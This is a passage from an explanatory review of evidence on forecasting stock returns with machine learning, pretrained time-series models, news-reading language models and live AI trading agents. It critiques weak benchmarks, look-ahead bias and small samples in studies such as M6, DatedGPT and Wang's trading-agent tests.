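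Sitaula and Opitz's test makes the task harder than necessary because the models forecast price levels. Such a model has to estimate the relationship between today's price and tomorrow's, which is almost exactly one for one, and small errors in that estimate substantially worsen its forecasts. The index also rose from about 4,500 to over 6,000 during the test, far above the levels in the data used to fit the models. A model of daily changes would avoid both problems, and Sitaula and Opitz recommend forecasting returns, volatility or direction instead of price levels.

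### Pretrained time-series models

Forecasting returns removes the problem with price levels, but a weak benchmark can still make a useless forecast look good. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, tested a newer kind of model on daily returns. These models, such as TimesFM, Moirai and Chronos, are trained on large collections of series from many fields and can then forecast a new series without being fitted to it.

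Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin compared pretrained models with networks trained separately on each stock, using the daily returns of Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, JPMorgan and Meta. The models forecast the next 20 days from the previous 512, ten times between August 2024 and February 2026. Calculating returns in two ways for each of the five stocks gave ten tasks. The pretrained models had the lowest error on eight of them.

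The pretrained models did much worse against a forecast of zero. The four best-ranked models each beat it on only four of the ten tasks, and the others beat it on none. Of the ten reported tests against zero, only those for Chronos on Amazon and Moirai on Alphabet were significant. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin call these tests exploratory because they did not adjust for the number of tests.

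Both successes are implausibly large. Moirai's average absolute error on Alphabet was 23% below that of the zero forecast. If returns are roughly normal, that implies a daily R² of about 40% and an annual Sharpe ratio of about 13. The same calculation for Chronos on Amazon gives a Sharpe ratio of about 7. The published error figures are also inconsistent. For Apple, TimesFM has a lower error than Chronos but a worse score relative to the zero forecast, which could not happen if both had forecast the same days. A scoring fault is a more likely explanation than real forecasting skill, and it also puts the ranking of the models in doubt.

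The study also compares each model with a rule that repeats the return from five trading days earlier. On this measure, the ratio of the model's average absolute error to the rule's, the best results for the five stocks ranged from 0.53 to 0.81. Values below one look like skill, but the rule is a very weak benchmark. Last week's return contains its own random shock, so using it as a forecast adds that shock to the error. If daily returns are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then

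average of |rₜ| = σ√(2/π)

average of |rₜ − rₜ₋₅| = √2 × σ√(2/π)

The first line is the average error of a zero forecast and the second is the rule's, so the zero forecast has a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71. In squared errors, the zero forecast would have an R² of 50% against last week's return. TimesFM's ratio for Apple was 0.63, although its error was about 3% larger than the zero forecast's. The best ratios for JPMorgan and Meta, 0.77 and 0.81, are worse than the 0.71 expected of a zero forecast.

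Training on financial data from the start may help more. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin cite a 2025 study by Rahimikia, Ni and Wang that used a large global panel of stocks. Off-the-shelf pretrained models did worse than ordinary tree ensembles and neural networks, even after further training on returns. Models trained from the start on financial data closed much of the gap and sometimes produced better portfolios. This fits the stock-level evidence, where models do best when they can compare thousands of stocks in the same month.

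### Language models that read the news

Language models can use text, which price-based models leave out. In *ChatGPT and Deepseek*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT the front-page headlines and alerts of the *Wall Street Journal* from 1996 to 2022 and asked it to pick out good and bad news for the market. They then used each month's share of good news to forecast the market's excess return the next month.

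For 2006 to 2022, the forecasts had an out-of-sample R² of 1.17% against the historical average. A strategy based on them had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.51, compared with 0.30 for the market. The share of bad news did not predict returns. Chen and colleagues suggest that investors react quickly to bad news and slowly to good news, especially in downturns.

Chen and colleagues report that the R² is statistically significant, but the test period has only 204 months. By the earlier arithmetic, an R² of this size has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the gain in accuracy could easily be chance. ChatGPT was also the only tool tested that worked. A standard list of positive and negative words, the older language model BERT and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 all failed. Chen and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's failure to its training, which put more emphasis on Chinese text, but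 ChatGPT's success could also be luck. If the headlines contain a usable signal, it is odd that another capable model could not detect it.

#### Outcomes in the training text

These forecasts may also suffer from look-ahead bias. GPT-3.5, the version of ChatGPT in the main test, was trained on text up to September 2021, including articles written after most of the events in the test. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of Kodak, whose shares rose about 318% in a day after news of a US government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. A model trained on later text may rate the original headline as excellent news because its training text linked the loan to the surge, information that an investor reading the headline that morning did not have.

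Chen and colleagues defend their result in three ways:

- The meaning of language is stable and nobody trained the model to forecast returns. GPT-4, trained on later text, gave similar or slightly weaker results. That makes deliberate tuning unlikely, but a model can absorb outcomes without it.
- ChatGPT's lead over BERT, which dates from 2018, was steady and did not jump between 2018 and 2021. But the much larger ChatGPT could have absorbed more about every year since 2006, which would also produce a steady lead.
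- Weekly forecasts did not get significantly worse after September 2021. This is the right test, but the data end about 65 weeks later, too soon to detect even the complete loss of such a small signal.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured recall directly. Without supplying any data, Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. The answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves and gave the right direction 75% of the time. For windows after the model's training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which was not distinguishable from zero. The best monthly R² in Gu and colleagues' study, 0.4%, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, so even a small amount of recall could outweigh any real forecasting skill in a test on past data.

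Researchers can hide company names and dates from the model, but *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* warns that subtler forms of recall remain. They can also test only on events after the training cutoff, which removes the bias but leaves few months of data. Or they can train new models on text that stops at a chosen date. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a separate model from scratch for each cutoff on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). To check a cutoff, the study measures how well the model predicts text from each year. The model with a 2020 cutoff predicts text less and less accurately for each year after 2020.

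*DatedGPT* then compares portfolios built from the models' readings of news about individual stocks, with and without look-ahead bias. Its own model had an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.20 without the bias and 3.65 with it. The bias raised the ratio from 3.37 to 3.52 for a second family of date-limited models and from 0.86 to 1.46 for a further-trained version of that family, but produced no gain for a third family. Most of the return in the two stronger families therefore did not depend on the bias, which is good evidence that language models can extract useful information about single stocks from news. This doesn't show that an investor could have kept those profits, because portfolios that follow the news usually trade heavily.

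Mishandling the timing of news can create a false profit in a test, even when the model has no memory of the period. Many tests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so they trade on a headline published at 16:05 at the closing price set at 16:00. Wang tested a simple rule on 2026 data that bought a stock for a day after good earnings news and sold it short after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% a trade. When Wang used the actual publication times and traded at the next opening price, it lost 0.07% a trade. The 178 headlines published after the close accounted for the difference.

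### The M6 competition

A live contest rules out all these forms of look-ahead bias, because competitors submit their forecasts before the outcomes exist. The largest such test, M6, ran for twelve four-week periods from March 2022 to February 2023, with $300,000 in prizes. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules and results. Teams could use any method, so the contest tested forecasters in general, not only machine learning.

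The contest covered 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds. For each asset, teams gave the probability that its return would fall in each fifth of the ranking of all 100. They also chose a portfolio, which could include short positions. The organisers scored the forecast for each asset by

score = (1/5) × Σⱼ (Fⱼ − Oⱼ)², summed over j = 1 to 5

Fⱼ is the total probability the team gave to the lowest j groups. Oⱼ is 1 if the asset finished in one of those groups and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores zero. A team that gives every group a probability of 20% scores 0.24 if the asset finishes in the top or bottom group, 0.12 if it finishes in the second or fourth and 0.08 if it finishes in the middle, an average of 0.16. A team without skill that is always certain of the top group does worse, averaging 0.40.

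Of the 163 teams that entered at the start, 38 (23.3%) beat the equal-probability forecast over the year. The median score was 0.162, slightly worse than that forecast. Even the 38 teams were overconfident, since outcomes to which they gave high probabilities happened less often than they predicted.

The organisers judged portfolios by their return divided by its standard deviation and compared them with an equal-weighted holding of all 100 assets. Overall, 47 teams (28.8%) beat this benchmark, but none did so in all twelve periods. Eleven teams (6.7%) beat both the investment and forecasting benchmarks, which is the share one would expect if success at the two tasks were unrelated (23.3% of 28.8%). Among teams that submitted forecasts of their own, the correlation between forecasting and investment scores was 0.04. The best investors also did not put more money into the assets they forecast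 more accurately.

M6 is weaker evidence against skilled forecasters than these shares suggest. Many teams lost interest, and 39 of the 163 made a single submission that the organisers reused all year. The portfolio benchmark also did well, gaining 0.5% while the S&P 500 lost about 4%, according to *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (Schneider, Rankin and colleagues, 2024). The same paper reports that 58% of the teams lost money, but about 69% beat the S&P 500. Most teams did no better than randomly chosen portfolios, whether those only bought assets or also sold some short.

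The winners' results are also hard to interpret. Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, found no evidence that the spread of Sharpe ratios was wider than luck would produce if every team had the same expected ratio (p = 0.926). Simulated teams that picked positions at random produced results as extreme as the real ones. The test has little power, though, because a Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1. Staněk also shows that a team without skill can improve its chance of first place by choosing positions according to its current rank. A prize for first place rewards this behaviour, so the winning portfolio need not have the best expected return.

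### AI trading agents

Since 2025 several groups have let language models trade as agents, programs that read prices and news and then place orders, with conflicting early results. *StockBench* (2025) tested agents over several months after their training cutoffs and found that most struggled to beat buying and holding. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that agents often beat buying and holding in live trading, but its figures vary too much to show which agent has skill. One system gained 41% on Tesla shares, with a Sharpe ratio of 6.47. On the biotechnology company BioMarin, the same system gained 3.8% with GPT-4.1 and lost 6.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.

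*LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested agents live for 50 days in the stock market and in prediction markets, where people bet on events. Success in one market did not carry over to the other, and models with high scores on general tests did not trade better. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a live contest with simulated money, begun in November 2025, in which agents could explain financial concepts but often failed to act on them profitably.

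The worst results come from Alpha Arena, a series of contests run by the start-up Nof1. In the first, four of six models lost money trading cryptocurrencies, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*. ThinkAdvisor (2026) describes a later round in which eight leading AI systems traded US technology stocks in four two-week contests, each starting every contest with $10,000. Together they lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Two weeks is far too short to measure skill, but a loss that large suggests poor control of risk. ThinkAdvisor reports that the models traded too much and made very different decisions when given identical instructions. One of the four contests also involved high leverage, which magnifies losses.

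#### Separating stock-picking from market exposure

Raw returns can make an agent look skilled when it has only held a rising market. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tested ten agents on large Chinese stocks between 2024 and 2026, with company identities hidden, and split their returns into market exposure, style (such as a preference for certain kinds of stock) and stock selection. Market and style exposure explained most of the returns, and there was little sign of lasting skill in choosing stocks. The raw returns alone would have given a different impression, since the best agent gained 85.3% while the index gained 36.9%, though another agent lost 24.2% (Klement, 2026, *AI cannot pick stocks*).

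Wang's November 2026 study has the most detailed evidence on newer models. Six models from four companies traded 56 large US stocks over three separate periods, in 91 runs. They made decisions once every five trading days, could only buy stocks or hold cash, and paid realistic trading costs. Wang showed them only headlines published before each decision. Each model had at least one run in each period with company names and dates hidden, and the table summarises those runs.

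| | 2020 crash and rebound | 2022 bear market | January to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund, % | +17.2 | −18.6 | +12.1 |
| Range of the six models' average returns, % | +0.9 to +25.4 | −8.4 to +1.4 | −0.6 to +8.1 |
| Average share of money in stocks, % | 49 | 44 | 57 |
| Simple trend-following rule, % | +67.4 | −5.9 | +19.0 |

The agents lost less than the market in 2022 mainly because they held more than half their money in cash. In 2020 they sold during the crash and were slow to buy back in. Their average share in stocks was 69% at the peak in February, 14% at the low in March and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. Part of every 2020 result also comes from hindsight, because Wang's list contains companies that are large today. Holding all 56 companies in equal amounts would have earned 40.1%.

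Wang regressed each run's daily return on the returns of the market, small companies, growth stocks and momentum, and found no significant alpha in any of the 91 runs. The regression could detect only a very large alpha in a single run, about 14% a year, so the average across all runs is more informative. That average was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Replacing the stock in each trade with a random one from the same sector on the same day would have done about as well.

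The news did not help either. Every model that traded more than occasionally favoured stocks with positive headlines, but positive headlines had almost no correlation (0.004) with a stock's return relative to the market over the next five days. When Wang removed the headlines from two models' runs, their returns changed by only −0.3 percentage points on average (interval −3.4 to +2.7). This need not contradict the results in *DatedGPT*, because Wang's agents traded weekly in very large companies, whose prices probably absorb news quickly, and placed their orders at the next opening price.

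GPT-5.6 Luna recalled the direction of most 2022 price moves when asked directly, yet none of its runs earned a significant alpha, even with real names and dates. Any look-ahead bias should have raised the returns for 2020 and 2022, which makes this failure more convincing. But Wang's models were small or mid-sized, so the results do not rule out better trading by the largest ones. Ranking the models would also take many runs, because two runs of the same model in the same period differed by 5.2 percentage points on average, more than half the 8.7-point gap between the best and worst models in 2026.

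*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Its simulated trading account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4% for an S&P 500 fund, although it fell further from its peak than the fund did. The system combines language models that analyse news with a portfolio built on momentum. During the trial, however, the account ran on fixed fallback rules, so its gain is not evidence that the language models added anything. In replays of past data, holding a constant share of cash did about as well as letting the models' views set that share. The trend-following rule in Wang's test, which uses no language model, also beat the market in 2026.
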